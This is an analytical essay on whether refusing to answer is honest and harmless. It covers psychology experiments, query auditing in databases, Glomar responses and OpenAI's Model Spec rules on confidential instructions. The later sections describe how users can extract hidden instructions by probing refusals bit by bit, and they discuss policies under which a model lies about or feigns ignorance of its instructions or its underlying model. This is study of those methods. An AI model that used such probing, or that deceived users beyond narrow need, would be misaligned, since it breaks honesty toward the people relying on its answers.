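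So silence can hide more than Johnson supposed. But the experiment offers limited comfort to anyone with a secret, because Jin and colleagues found this credulity without repeated feedback, which someone questioning an AI assistant can easily get. He can ask the clinic's assistant about himself and about a friend, knowing that neither has been there. If it says "no" both times but refuses to answer about the man he is really interested in, he can infer that the refusal probably means "yes".

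Customers in an ordinary market may never get that chance. A column on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what a company's silence means. If people applied the same lesson to secrets that deserve protection, refusing to answer would protect those secrets less well.

Other experiments suggest that silence can damage a person's reputation more than a confession would. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments on people who withhold information about themselves. Observers judged these "hiders" negatively in the first experiment. Two more showed that the negative judgements arise when people choose to hide something, and another two traced the judgements to a loss of trust. The hiders did not anticipate this reaction.

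In a test described by the magazine Discover, participants playing the part of an employer said they would rather hire a candidate who admitted to using drugs than one who left the question unanswered. If they had only read the blank as an admission, they should have rated the two candidates about equally, so they seem to have held the refusal itself against the candidate as well. Discover also reports that the dating site Match.com displays a skipped question as "I'll tell you later!", which sounds friendlier than a refusal and is presumably often untrue.

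The two sets of results are compatible. Many receivers in Jin and colleagues' study were too generous in their conclusions about the hidden information, while observers in John and colleagues' study judged the person hiding it harshly. An employer could underestimate how likely a silent candidate is to use drugs and still distrust that candidate for not answering.

Neither study was about AI assistants, and the work on hiders concerns people withholding facts about themselves, whereas a clinic's assistant that won't discuss patients is protecting someone else. Since the bad impression arises when people choose to hide something, an assistant might also avoid some of it by explaining that it has to follow a rule, if that is true.

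### What this does to the premises

A refusal that gives away the secret doesn't undermine the premise that refusing is honest. It fails to protect the secret, but it is hardly deceptive, because the asker is left with a true belief. Refusing is harder to call honest when people draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose a man wrongly suspected of writing the Junius letters declines to say whether he did, knowing that people will take him for the author. He has not lied, but he foresees that they will believe something false. Sidgwick found no agreement on whether truthfulness covers only what we actually affirm or also the conclusions we foresee that people will draw.

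By the standard of non-deception used here, whether the suspect deceives anyone by refusing to answer depends on his intention. He deceives people, without saying anything false, if he enjoys the fame and refuses so that they will think he is Junius, but not if he refuses on principle and regrets the misunderstanding. The owner of the £1,000 car also deceives buyers if he stays silent because he expects them to assume something better. Refusing is therefore not always honest by this standard, but an assistant meets the standard if it refuses in order to protect a secret and not to plant a false belief.

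The premise that refusing does no harm beyond being unhelpful is harder to defend. Firmus suffered a great deal of pain for his refusal, the silent job candidate loses the job, and the innocent suspect gets a reputation for writing libels. An assistant can't suffer as Firmus did, but its refusal can throw suspicion on the person it was asked about, even if there was nothing to hide.

Refusing to answer can do harm, as a case in Augustine's *Against Lying* shows. A dangerously ill man asks you whether his only son is still alive. You know that the son is dead, and the news could kill the father. Answering "He is alive" or "I don't know" would be a lie. If you evade the question or stay silent, he will see that you are afraid to tell him and unwilling to lie, and he will know that his son is dead. Augustine admitted that the case moved him deeply. He had already noted in *On Lying* that giving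 a sick man no answer might hurt him even more.

Only two kinds of reply to the father are honest, telling him and declining to tell him. Both give him the news, so neither is harmless. In the notation of the formal version, H(q) ∩ S(q) is empty. One such request is enough to show that refusing is not always harmless.

If telling a man in the father's condition that his son is dead counts as harming him, so does letting him find out from an obvious refusal. A defender of the refusal argument could reply that the father's own inference does the damage, but the words "he is dead" also can't hurt him until he hears and understands them. A stronger reply is that the refusal reveals the death only because the father knows an ordinary visitor would gladly have said that the son was well. A hospital that never gave patients any news of their families, good or bad, could refuse without telling him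 anything.

An assistant can always refuse in the sense that a speaker can decline to say the words. The visitor at the bedside can decline too, but refusing will not keep the father from learning that his son is dead.

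## The database that declines: how a denial reveals the data

Kant and Johnson could only predict what people would infer from a silence. Computer scientists can calculate what a database's refusal reveals, because the database follows a program when it refuses, and anyone who knows the program can reason backwards from the refusal to the data. Computer scientists have also designed rules under which a refusal reveals nothing, and worked out what is lost by using them.

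### Query auditing

Hospitals and statistics offices often want researchers to learn about a group without learning about any one person in it. They can let researchers ask for sums, averages and maximums but not for individual values, though this restriction alone doesn't protect people. Someone who asks for the total salary of Ann, Bob and Carol, and then for the total salary of Ann and Bob, can subtract to get Carol's. Maximums have the same weakness. If the higher of Ann's and Bob's scores is 9, and the higher of Ann's and Carol's is 4, then Bob's must be 9. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer (2018), in *The future of statistical disclosure control*, a review for Britain's government statisticians, call a sequence of questions like this a tracker and report that an attacker can build one for any group of records without much effort.

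Query auditing is a defence against such sequences. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, describe a program called an auditor that sits between the asker and the data. For each question, it checks whether the true answer, combined with its earlier answers, would let the asker deduce something forbidden, such as one person's exact value. If so, it replies "Denied". Otherwise it gives the true answer. The auditor never gives a false answer, and it refuses only to protect somebody, as the refusal argument recommends.

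Whether an answer is safe depends on what the asker already knows. Suppose someone has learned that x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1. Many combinations of numbers fit these equations, but only one does if each value is 0 or 1, perhaps recording whether somebody is a patient. The last two equations make x and y equal, and the first means they can't both be 1, so x and y are 0 and w and z are 1.

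With yes-or-no data like this, the total for any group might equal the size of the group, which would reveal that everyone in it is a patient. An auditor that denied every question whose answer might reveal something would therefore have to deny them all. It could answer some questions if it looked at the actual data and denied only those whose true answers would reveal something, but its denials would then depend on the data and could reveal it.

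### Two denials that gave the data away

Shmatikov takes two examples of this from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. In one of them, three people have private values, and the auditor must not let anybody learn any of the values exactly. An asker requests the sum and gets 15. The asker then requests the largest of the three values, and the auditor denies the request. The asker can reason as follows:

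1. The three values average 5, so the largest is at least 5.
2. If the largest were more than 5, say 9, the auditor could safely have said so. The asker wouldn't know which person had the 9, or how the other two divided the remaining 6.
3. If the largest were exactly 5, nobody could have less than 5 without bringing the sum below 15. All three values would be 5, and answering would reveal them.
4. The auditor denies a request only when the answer would reveal somebody's value. It denied this one, so all three values are 5.

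The denial disclosed everything the answer would have. The auditor had applied its rule correctly, and all its responses were true.

In Nissim's other example, the values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must keep the asker from learning any of them to within one unit. The asker requests the sum of d₁ and d₂, and the auditor denies it. The asker then requests the sum of d₂ and d₃ and gets 50.

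The sum of two such values reveals them closely only if it is very small or very large. A sum of 60 would leave d₁ anywhere between 0 and 60. A sum of 1 or less puts both values between 0 and 1, and a sum of 199 or more puts both between 99 and 100. The asker can therefore infer from the denial that d₁ and d₂ are both near 0 or both near 100. They can't be near 100, because d₂ and d₃ add up to 50 and neither can be negative. So d₁ and d₂ are between 0 and 1, and d₃, which is 50 minus d₂, is between 49 and 50.

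The question that the auditor denied did not involve the third person. The one answer about that person would, by itself, have left d₃ anywhere between 0 and 50. That answer became dangerous only when combined with the denial, which the auditor had ignored when it checked the second question. Shmatikov calls this the obvious problem with denials, and the information in the denial itself the subtle problem. The slides compare such denials to Colonel Oliver North's refusal, on his lawyer's advice, to answer questions about the Iran-Contra arms deal.

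In *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014), Lu, Vaidya and colleagues propose that an auditor should work out everything each denial reveals and treat that information as known when deciding whether to answer later questions. In the second example, the auditor would then have denied both requests. This would not have been enough in the first example, because a single denial revealed all three values.

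### Deciding without looking at the data

The remedy Shmatikov presents comes from a 2005 paper by Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim. They call an auditor *simulatable* if someone with no access to the data could predict its denials from only the earlier questions, the answers to them and the new question. The asker already has this information, so they could predict a denial too and learn nothing about the data from it.

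To keep a denial from revealing data, the auditor can consider every set of values that fits its earlier answers, including sets that don't match the real data. If the true answer would reveal protected information in any of these sets, the auditor denies the question whatever the real values are. In the example of the sum and the maximum, the asker knows only that the three values add up to 15. All three could be 5, and a maximum of 5 would then reveal them, so the auditor always denies the request for the maximum. The denial therefore rules out none of the combinations that were possible before it.

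This protection blocks many harmless answers. If the three values are non-negative whole numbers, they can add up to 15 in 136 ways, and they are all equal in only one. In the other 135, the auditor denies the request because of what the answer would have been with different data.

For values with known limits, such a rule can block every answer. Any group of values between 0 and 100 might add up to 1 or less, so an auditor that had to guard against that possibility could never give a sum. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim also proposed a looser definition of a breach. It allows the asker to learn something, as long as the probability that a value lies in any small range doesn't change much. They showed that a simulatable auditor can handle sums under that definition.

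The result partly supports the refusal argument, since it shows that a database can refuse without revealing anything. But refusing sacrifices more helpfulness than the formal version of the argument implies, because a simulatable auditor has to decide whether to refuse before it looks at the true answer. It therefore withholds many answers that would have been honest, harmless and helpful.

Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer note that statistics offices could eliminate the risk of disclosure by suppressing all their data, but don't because they need to publish something useful. The review adds that denying questions is difficult in practice, because the auditor needs a lot of computation to keep track of everything it has already answered, and people can collude by asking different questions and sharing the answers. An AI assistant that treats every conversation separately is even more exposed, because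 one person can ask the different questions in separate conversations.

The main alternative is to add random noise to the data or the answers. One approach of this kind, differential privacy, limits how much an answer can reveal about whether any given person is in the data. A noisy total is honest if it is labeled as approximate. The addiction clinic's assistant can't use this method when someone asks whether a man is a patient, because a "yes" or "no" can't be approximate, and noise would make some of its answers false.

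### How much a refusal reveals

As with the men suspected of being Junius, a refusal can change what an asker believes without settling the matter. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. Let p be the probability, before asking, that the secret is true. Let a be the probability that the assistant refuses if the secret is true, and b the probability that it refuses if the secret is false. After a refusal, the probability that the secret is true is

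pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If a is greater than b, a refusal raises the probability. If a and b are equal, they cancel out and the probability stays at p. So a refusal can be uninformative even if the assistant often answers, as long as it refuses equally often whether the secret is true or false. A simulatable auditor always meets this condition because its decision doesn't depend on the data.

Suppose the asker at the clinic starts with a 1% probability that the man is a patient, as if he had been picked at random from 1,000 men, 10 of whom are patients. The assistant always refuses to discuss patients, so a is 1, and how much a refusal reveals depends only on how often the assistant refuses to discuss the other 990.

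| Whom the assistant refuses to discuss | Refusals about patients | Refusals about other men | Probability, after a refusal, that the man is a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients only | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Patients and 10% of other men | 10 | 99 | About 9% |
| Patients and half of other men | 10 | 495 | About 2% |
| Everyone | 10 | 990 | 1% |

If the assistant also refuses to discuss a tenth of the men who aren't patients, it can still truthfully answer "no" about the rest. A refusal then leaves the asker thinking that the man probably isn't a patient, but about nine times as suspicious as before.

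The compromise works much worse for a man whom people already suspect. If his employer thinks there is a 50% chance that he is a patient, the same refusal raises that estimate to about 91%. The refusal multiplies the odds by ten for both askers, but the employer started with much higher odds. This policy therefore gives the least protection to the people who most need it.

It also fails if the asker can try again. An AI assistant's replies often vary between attempts. If it made a fresh random choice each time, it would always refuse to answer about a patient, but would soon answer "no" about most other men. Starting from 1%, two refusals in a row would raise the probability that a man is a patient to about 50%, and three would raise it to about 91%. The assistant would have to choose once which other men to refuse to discuss, and keep to that choice in every conversation. An assistant that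 always refuses avoids both problems, since a and b are both 1 however suspicious the asker is and however often he asks.

Some researchers have tried to limit the asker's confidence directly. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies*, a presentation on protecting personal data, considers a rule that rejects a question if the answer would lead an attacker to give the actual secret a probability above 0.15. The difficulty is the same as with Nissim's auditor. Suppose an attacker thinks that a woman is equally likely to be any age from 20 to 29, and asks whether she is under 23. A "no" would leave seven possible ages, each with a probability of about 0.14, so the rule allows it. A "yes" would leave three, each with a probability of about 0.33, so the rule forbids it. The database would therefore reject the question only if she was under 23, and the attacker could infer this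 from the rejection. The presentation's solution is to check the limit for every possible secret, not just the real one, so that the database would reject this question whatever her age.

### Refusing or lying

All of these programs either tell the truth or refuse. In research on controlled query evaluation, a database may also lie, so the two ways of keeping a secret can be compared. Biskup and Weibert, in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, credit the method of refusing to a 1983 paper by George Sicherman, Wiebren de Jonge and Reind van de Riet, and the method of lying to a paper from 1995. Joachim Biskup and Piero Bonatti compared the two in 2001 and published a combination of them in 2004. AIhub's *Enhancing controlled query evaluation through epistemic policies* (2024) describes a version with a richer language for the rules about what to protect.

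Controlled query evaluation deals with facts instead of totals. An administrator lists "potential secrets", statements that a user must never be able to infer if they are true, such as "this person has AIDS". If the person doesn't have it, the database may say so. A program called a censor logs what the user knows, including background knowledge, and checks each true answer before the user sees it. If the answer is dangerous, the censor replaces it with a refusal or a lie.

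Biskup and Weibert require the censor to protect a secret even from a user who knows the list of potential secrets and how the censor works. Whatever the user asks, there must be another possible database in which the secret is not true and which would have produced exactly the same replies, so the user can't tell which database is real.

Biskup (2016), in *Selected Results and Related Issues of Confidentiality-Preserving Controlled Interaction Execution*, gives the rule that each kind of censor follows:

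- **Refusing.** The database refuses if either a "yes" or a "no", added to what the user knows, would imply a secret. It makes an exception if the user already knows the answer.
- **Lying.** The database lies if the truth, added to what the user knows, would imply that at least one of the secrets is true, even if it left open which one.
- **Combining the two.** If the truth would imply a particular secret, the database lies, unless the lie would imply a secret too. In that case it refuses.

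Biskup illustrates the problem with a patient called Lisa, who has a broken arm and a broken leg. A client, perhaps her employer, may learn either that she has a low workload or that she has high costs, but not both. The client knows that a broken arm means a low workload and a broken leg means high costs. When the client asks whether her arm is broken, the database truthfully answers "yes". When the client then asks about her leg, the database has to refuse, because a second "yes" would complete the secret. If it refused only when the leg was broken, the client could infer the break from the refusal, so it also has to refuse when a patient's leg is fine. If the client had asked about the leg first, the database would have answered that question and refused the one about the arm.

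Biskup and Weibert call conclusions like the client's "meta inferences", because the user draws them from the censor's behaviour rather than its answers. Their remedy, like the simulatable auditor's, is to add refusals where the true answer was harmless. They acknowledge that this makes the database less cooperative.

Lying has a different cost. Suppose that a man has cancer but not AIDS, that both diagnoses are potential secrets, and that the user knows nothing about him at the start. Applying Biskup's rules to two pairs of questions gives these replies:

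| Method | "Cancer?", then "AIDS?" | "Cancer or AIDS?", then "Cancer?" |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Refuses both | "Yes" (true), then refuses |
| Lying | "No" (lie), then "No" (true) | "No" (lie), then "No" (lie) |
| Combining the two | "No" (lie), then "No" (true) | "Yes" (true), then refuses |

The last column shows why a lying database has to protect more than the individual secrets. If it confirmed that the man had cancer or AIDS, it would have no safe reply if the user then asked about cancer. "Yes" would reveal the cancer, and "no" would imply AIDS. Biskup, Seiler and Weibert call these "hopeless situations" in *Controlled Query Evaluation and Inference-free View Updates*. To avoid them, the database must deny at the start that he has either disease, even though confirming it would not reveal which one. A refusing database can safely confirm that he has one of the two, because it can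 refuse the next question. But it also refuses to say whether he has AIDS, although he doesn't and a truthful "no" would have been harmless.

Biskup reports that, by this standard, all three methods keep the secrets against any sequence of questions. Biskup and Bonatti showed that the combined method can be more cooperative than the other two. An honest assistant can use only the first row of the table, so it may have to withhold more than a database that is allowed to lie.

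A database that refuses instead of lying doesn't have to give up any secrecy, at least when the asker knows the rules. A clinic that lied to protect its patients would say "no" about every name. Anyone who knew this would learn nothing from the "no", just as they would learn nothing if the clinic always refused. Lying keeps more secret only from askers who don't know the rule, and they may come away with a false belief. Biskup and Weibert say the main disadvantage of refusing is that the user immediately notices that the database is withholding something. The advantage is that every answer the user does get is true. They point out that this matters in a hospital, where doctors and nurses need reliable information to choose the right medication.

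### "I don't know"

Real databases have gaps, so the true answer to a question can be "unknown" as well as "yes" or "no". *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert, 2005) shows how each method handles this third answer. If "yes" is the only dangerous answer, a database using the lying method can return "unknown" instead. Biskup and Weibert classify this feigned ignorance as a lie.

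An honest "I don't know" can also reveal a secret. Suppose a hospital moves the records of its cancer patients to a separate system. Anyone who knows this could infer that a man has cancer if the main system truthfully reports that it has no information on him. The refusing censor therefore has to withhold some honest "I don't know" answers too. Biskup and Weibert's table of rules for this censor lists four kinds of case in which the database refuses because the answer would reveal a secret. They add three more in which it refuses only so that the other refusals won't reveal one, and they prove that no smaller number would be enough.

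These additional refusals meet their standard of secrecy, which requires only that the secret might be false, not that it is unlikely to be true. When "yes" is the only dangerous answer, their censor refuses if the answer is "yes" or if the database lacks the answer, and it gives a truthful "no" otherwise. Suppose the clinic's assistant followed this rule, and the 1,000 men included 10 patients and 5 men whose records were missing. It would refuse to discuss those 15 men and truthfully say that the other 985 were not patients. A refusal would raise the probability that a man was a patient from 1% to 67%. This would meet the standard because the asker couldn't be certain, but an employer might act without certainty. To pass the test from Bayes' rule, the assistant would have to refuse to discuss the other 985 men as well.

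### Refusing to act

Requests to change the data raise the same problem. Biskup, Seiler and Weibert give an abstract example in which a database does not allow two statements, a and b, to both be true. A user who isn't supposed to know whether b is true asks the database to make a true. The database would accept the change if b were false, so when it refuses, the user infers that b is true.

A caller could try this on the clinic's assistant, which books appointments. Suppose the booking system won't give a first appointment to anyone who is already a patient. The caller tries to book a first appointment in the man's name, and the assistant says it can't. The caller now knows that the man is a patient, without having asked any questions about him.

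Biskup and colleagues solve this in their framework, which relies on lying, by having the database report a change it hasn't made. The clinic's assistant would tell the caller that it had booked the appointment and then not book it. That would keep the secret, but it would be a lie, and it could do real harm if the caller was an honest relative trying to get the man help. An honest assistant would have to refuse before it checked the records, for example by telling every caller that it only books first appointments for people who contact the clinic themselves. Relatives of men who had never been patients would then go without its help too.

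## Neither confirm nor deny: the CIA's reply and OpenAI's rules on confidential instructions

When American government agencies want to avoid revealing whether requested records exist, their standard reply is that they can "neither confirm nor deny" it. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after a ship whose purpose the CIA was trying to hide. OpenAI tells its models to refuse in a similar way when users ask about confidential instructions, but it also lets them lie if a refusal would give the secret away.

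### The ship and the request

A Soviet submarine sank in the Pacific in 1968. The CIA secretly arranged for a ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, to raise it, using the cover story that the businessman Howard Hughes was going to mine the seabed. The ship recovered part of the submarine in 1974. When reporters learned of the project, the CIA asked them not to publish the story, but it came out in early 1975.

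The journalist Harriet Phillippi then asked the CIA for its records of those attempts to keep the story out of the news. She made the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to see federal records unless an exemption applies. An agency with no relevant records normally says so. If it has records it wants to keep secret, it normally admits to having them and claims an exemption.

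That second reply would have revealed the CIA's interest in the ship even if nobody read the records, because an agency with files about keeping a ship out of the news must have some interest in it. The first reply, that there were no records, would have been a lie. So the CIA told Phillippi that it could neither confirm nor deny having such records.

In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), a federal appeals court accepted that an agency may reply like this when the existence of the records is itself a secret that the law protects. The judges treated the case as if Phillippi had asked for a document reading either "yes, we have such records" or "no, we don't", and the CIA had withheld it. But they sent the case back and told the CIA to explain publicly, in as much detail as possible, why it couldn't answer. The government later acknowledged the CIA's connection with the ship.

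The clinic's assistant faces the same choice of wording. "I can't show you his file" reveals that the clinic has a file on the man, while "I don't answer questions about who is a patient here" doesn't. This is presumably why the federal rule on addiction records forbids staff to say that the regulations restrict a particular person's records. The Glomar response also conceals more than the answer Augustine recommended. His householder admits that he knows where the fugitive is and hides only the place, while the CIA would not admit to knowing anything.

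Like a database's denial, the reply protects a secret only if the CIA also gives it when it has nothing to hide. The agency must therefore base its reply on the topic of the request, which the asker already knows, rather than on what its files contain.

Even then, the asker may learn something. Suppose he asks about an ordinary car ferry and the CIA replies that it has no records. If he then gets a Glomar response about another ship, he can infer that it is of a kind the CIA won't discuss. How much he learns depends on how many innocent ships also get a Glomar response.

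A Glomar response meets both of the weaker standards of honesty, because the agency makes no claim about the records and aims only to leave the asker uncertain.

### When officials have already answered

In 2010, the American Civil Liberties Union asked the CIA for records about using drones to kill particular people. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny having any. By the time the appeals court ruled in 2013, President Obama had publicly acknowledged American drone strikes, and his adviser John Brennan had defended them in a speech. Leon Panetta had also discussed how precise the strikes were while he was director of the CIA.

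In *ACLU v. CIA* (2013), the court held that the CIA could no longer give a Glomar response, which neither confirms nor denies that records exist. Officials had already spoken publicly about drone strikes, so it was not plausible that admitting to an "intelligence interest" in them would reveal a secret. The judges refused to endorse what they called a "fiction of deniability". They didn't need to decide whether the CIA flew the drones itself, because an intelligence agency would have records about the strikes whoever carried them out.

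After the ruling, the CIA could no longer refuse to say whether it had records, but it could still claim exemptions for their contents. It then acknowledged having records but kept withholding them from the ACLU, and the courts largely upheld the withholding.

American courts require an official acknowledgement before they reject a Glomar response, so a leak or a newspaper story isn't enough. This makes practical sense because readers can doubt a leak, and while they do, the agency's silence still protects something. Similarly, the addiction clinic's staff must not acknowledge a patient even to someone who already seems to know.

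An AI assistant could undo its own refusals as the officials undid the CIA's. It holds a vast number of conversations, and what it tells one person can reach everyone else. If the clinic's assistant confirms to one caller that the man is a patient, refusing later callers will protect him only from people who haven't heard about that call. Uniform refusals leave a caller's estimate of whether he is a patient unchanged, which helps little if the caller was already almost certain.

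### The price of refusing everyone

In the essay *Meta-Honesty* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, considered whether people who want never to lie could rely on Glomar responses. Their refusal to answer protects a secret only if they would also have refused when they had nothing to hide, which is harder for them to manage than for the CIA.

This policy is demanding. If you spend one evening in a hundred on something you want to keep private, and tell your friends about the other 99, they can tell from your silence about the hundredth that you are hiding something. To prevent that, you would have to stop telling them what you do in the evenings. An agency can train its staff to follow such a policy, but few people would want a friend who followed it.

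Yudkowsky thought this was too much to ask in ordinary life, and did not recommend an absolute rule against saying anything false. He suggested that people should lie only where an unusually honest person would, and should never lie about when they would lie. You can ask someone who follows this code when they would deceive you, and trust the answer. In return, the person asking must not use such questions to work out a particular secret.

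In the clinic example, 10 of the men are patients. If strangers are equally likely to ask about any of the 1,000, an assistant that refuses all such questions leaves 99 harmless ones unanswered for each patient it protects.

If p is the proportion of questions that concern a real secret, the number of harmless questions refused for each secret protected is (1 − p)/p.

| Proportion of questions that are about a patient | Harmless questions refused per patient protected |
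|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

Rare secrets are therefore the most expensive to protect. Let h be the harm of exposing one patient and c the cost of leaving one harmless question unanswered. Refusing everyone is better than refusing only about patients if

p × h > (1 − p) × c.

At the clinic, where p is 1%, exposing a patient has to be more than 99 times as bad as leaving a stranger's question unanswered for refusing to be justified. It very likely is, because the patient might lose his job, and most strangers have no good reason to know whether someone is being treated for addiction. The result would be different for a pharmacy whose assistant refused to discuss any drug because one in a thousand was dangerous, since customers need answers about the others.

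Refusing here sacrifices only helpfulness, as the refusal argument's fourth premise claims, but the people who go without help are those who ask about men who aren't patients. The assistant has no harmless answer to give someone who asks about a real patient.

### OpenAI's rules on confidential instructions

Companies that deploy an AI assistant usually give it instructions that users don't see. An airline might tell its customer service assistant which refunds it can offer and what tone to take with angry passengers. Some companies want to keep these instructions private, and users often try to find out what they are.

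OpenAI's rules for this are in its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document that describes how its models should behave. The version of October 27, 2025 gives every rule a level of authority. The rule against revealing privileged information is at the highest level, "root", so neither users nor the companies that build on OpenAI's models can override it. The rule against lying is only at "user" level, so an explicit instruction can override it.

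The difference in level matters because OpenAI wants a model to "default to inaction" when two root-level rules conflict. In a conversation, this would usually mean refusing. This default is close to the refusal argument, but it can't settle a conflict between honesty and confidentiality, since OpenAI didn't put honesty at the root level.

In most cases, OpenAI still wants the model to refuse. The model should avoid confirming or denying that it has confidential instructions, and its refusal should reveal nothing about their contents. This amounts to a Glomar response. OpenAI compares the model to a customer service agent who has studied a training manual. The agent can use the manual to answer customers' questions, but shouldn't disclose its text, or even that it exists, without permission.

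The wording of the refusal matters here too. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells a customer service assistant to reveal its instructions. OpenAI approves of a reply in which the assistant says it can't do that and offers other help. It marks a fuller refusal as a violation. In that reply, the assistant says it can't reveal the contents of the system message "verbatim or in a paraphrased form", which confirms that the message exists and repeats some of its wording.

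Normally, a model also mustn't mislead the user by silently following a hidden instruction. If a company has told it to use only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, it should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the figure in kilometres. Giving the figure in kilometres without comment counts as misleading, and refusing to answer at all counts as unhelpful. But if an instruction is explicitly marked as confidential, OpenAI allows the model to follow it without this acknowledgement.

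### Three questions about "delve"

In OpenAI's main example, a model is told never to use the word "delve" and that this instruction is strictly confidential. A user asks the model three questions, and the right kind of reply is different for each.

| What the user asks | Reply that OpenAI approves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the instructions include the word "delve" | A refusal | The model would have refused anyway |
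| Whether the model recognises a phrase, which in fact comes from the instruction | A vague remark about what the phrase could be | A refusal would confirm the guess |
| Whether it has seen the phrase recently, yes or no | "No" | "Yes" would reveal the secret |

The first refusal reveals nothing because the model refuses to discuss its instructions whether or not they mention "delve". In terms of Bayes' rule, it is equally likely to refuse in either case. The second question is different because people often ask an assistant whether it recognises a phrase, perhaps from a song or a poem, and it normally tries to answer. If it refuses with the same words as before, "Sorry, I can't help with that", the user can infer that this phrase is special.

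OpenAI accepts that the second reply is a lie of omission and the third a lie of commission. It also warns that some questions may leave the model no option but to lie. This warning implies that the refusal argument's third premise is false, at least if revealing a confidential instruction counts as a harm.

But it seems the model could instead tell the user that it never discusses whether a phrase appears in its instructions, and then describe where else the phrase might come from. If it did this whenever somebody asked about a phrase, whatever its instructions were, the reply would be honest and reveal nothing about them. The main difference from the reply OpenAI approves is that this one admits the model is holding something back.

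An assistant can still neither confirm nor deny when a user demands a yes or no. Kant's householder has to say one or the other because a murderer is threatening him. A user, however insistent, has no such power over an assistant, which can always reply in its own words.

So OpenAI's example shows what happens when a model refuses some questions about its instructions but answers nearly identical ones. It is not a true case in which every honest reply reveals the secret. The father asking about his dead son is a harder case, because the visitor at the bedside can't change how earlier visitors have answered such questions.

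A uniform policy would still have drawbacks. People who ask about a line of poetry would get a sentence about instructions they didn't know existed. The model would also need to behave the same way when it had no confidential instructions, and a company that builds one product on OpenAI's model can't arrange that for all the other products. OpenAI can, because it trains the model, but a trained model follows its policies imperfectly. If it refused slightly more often when a guess was right, a persistent user could detect the difference.

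In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer (a company or programmer using OpenAI's models) has told the model not to use the word "delve", and nobody has marked the instruction confidential. If the user asks whether the model is allowed to use the word, OpenAI wants it to say that it isn't, and considers refusing to answer excessive. Elsewhere in the document, however, OpenAI wants the model to refuse when a user asks if its instructions include the word "delve", although that instruction isn't marked confidential either.

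The examples don't strictly contradict each other, because the questions differ and one instruction comes from OpenAI while the other comes from a developer. But a user who was refused an answer to one question could learn much the same thing by asking the other, so the refusal wouldn't reliably protect the information.

### One bit at a time

OpenAI says that a refusal "can only reveal a single bit of information". A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. OpenAI adds that a determined adversary could ask repeatedly and reconstruct an entire confidential instruction from the pattern of refusals.

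Each well-chosen question can give an adversary one bit, which halves the number of possibilities, so k questions can distinguish between 2ᵏ of them. Ten questions are enough for about a thousand possibilities, and twenty for about a million. A long instruction contains far more than twenty bits, but a program can ask many questions with little effort. The same weakness lets someone recover one person's salary from a database that answers only questions about groups.

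The remark about a single bit is also true only on average. Suppose the clinic's assistant refuses to discuss patients and truthfully says "no" about everyone else. Most questions then get a "no", from which the asker learns very little. A refusal is rare, but it narrows 1,000 men down to 10, which is equivalent to between six and seven halvings.

Whether revealing a single bit is harmless depends on the size of the secret. One bit about a page of instructions reveals almost nothing. But whether a man is a patient is a yes-or-no question, so one bit can be the entire secret. OpenAI's worry about repeated questions is reasonable for a company protecting a long text, whereas the clinic has to get its first reply right.

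### Why lying ranks above disclosure

OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. Giving a good answer.
2. Refusing to answer.
3. Committing a lie of omission.
4. Committing a lie of commission.
5. Revealing confidential information.

The top of this list fits the refusal argument, since a model that can't give a good answer should refuse before it considers deceiving anyone. The bottom conflicts with it, because OpenAI would rather have the model lie than reveal the secret. Someone who treated honesty as an absolute rule would have to rank disclosure above both kinds of lie.

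OpenAI's reason for keeping some instructions secret helps to explain the order. A detailed policy on what a model must not tell people about weapons may itself contain dangerous information. Lying to protect that information is much easier to defend than lying about a banned word. But the ranking treats both cases the same, so in the "delve" example it favors lying to protect a trivial style preference if somebody has labeled it strictly confidential.

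In the Model Spec, a "lie of omission" means deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding, and OpenAI applies the term broadly. In another example, a user describes a procedure and wants confirmation that it would produce a chemical weapon. The approved reply is that the model isn't aware of any such application. OpenAI classes this as a lie of omission, but a model that does know of the application is feigning ignorance, which even a rule against only outright lies would forbid.

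OpenAI has two rules on when a model may lie to protect its instructions, and they don't quite match. Under the rule against lying, a model may lie only to protect instructions explicitly marked confidential, not those that are implicitly confidential. Under the rule on privileged information, it may lie as a last resort to protect marked information, and also if the user is clearly acting in bad faith to trick it into revealing its instructions. The rules therefore conflict when a user clearly acting in bad faith asks about an unmarked instruction.

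Developers can also tell a model to deceive users outright. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company has built a chatbot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want its users to know. It instructs the chatbot to say that it doesn't know or to deflect the question. When a user asks, the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure. OpenAI warns that companies using its models to mislead people may be violating its usage policies, but it doesn't expect the model to enforce those policies. The company asked for a lie even though Fred could easily have refused all questions about the technology it runs on.

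OpenAI has published the ranking, so anybody can find out when its models are supposed to lie, which is something like what Yudkowsky recommends. Publishing it makes the lies less useful. As with a lying database, people who know the rule can learn no less from a lie than from a uniform refusal, so lying hides a secret better only from people who don't know the rule. The policy also makes the model's truthful denials harder to believe, which matters to any user with a good reason to ask.

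OpenAI expects the problem to be extremely rare in normal use, because the questions usually come from people trying to trick the model. That is a reason not to worry much about the lies, but also a reason to think that openly refusing all such questions would make little difference to ordinary users.

### Whether the rules still apply

The Model Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it is usually up to three months ahead of the models' actual behavior, and the company doesn't claim that the models already follow it perfectly. The article also confirms that truthfulness is one of the defaults that only an explicit instruction can override.

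OpenAI has revised the document since October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for the August 18, 2026 update list changes about conversations with teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, along with a few small edits. None of the named changes concerns confidentiality.

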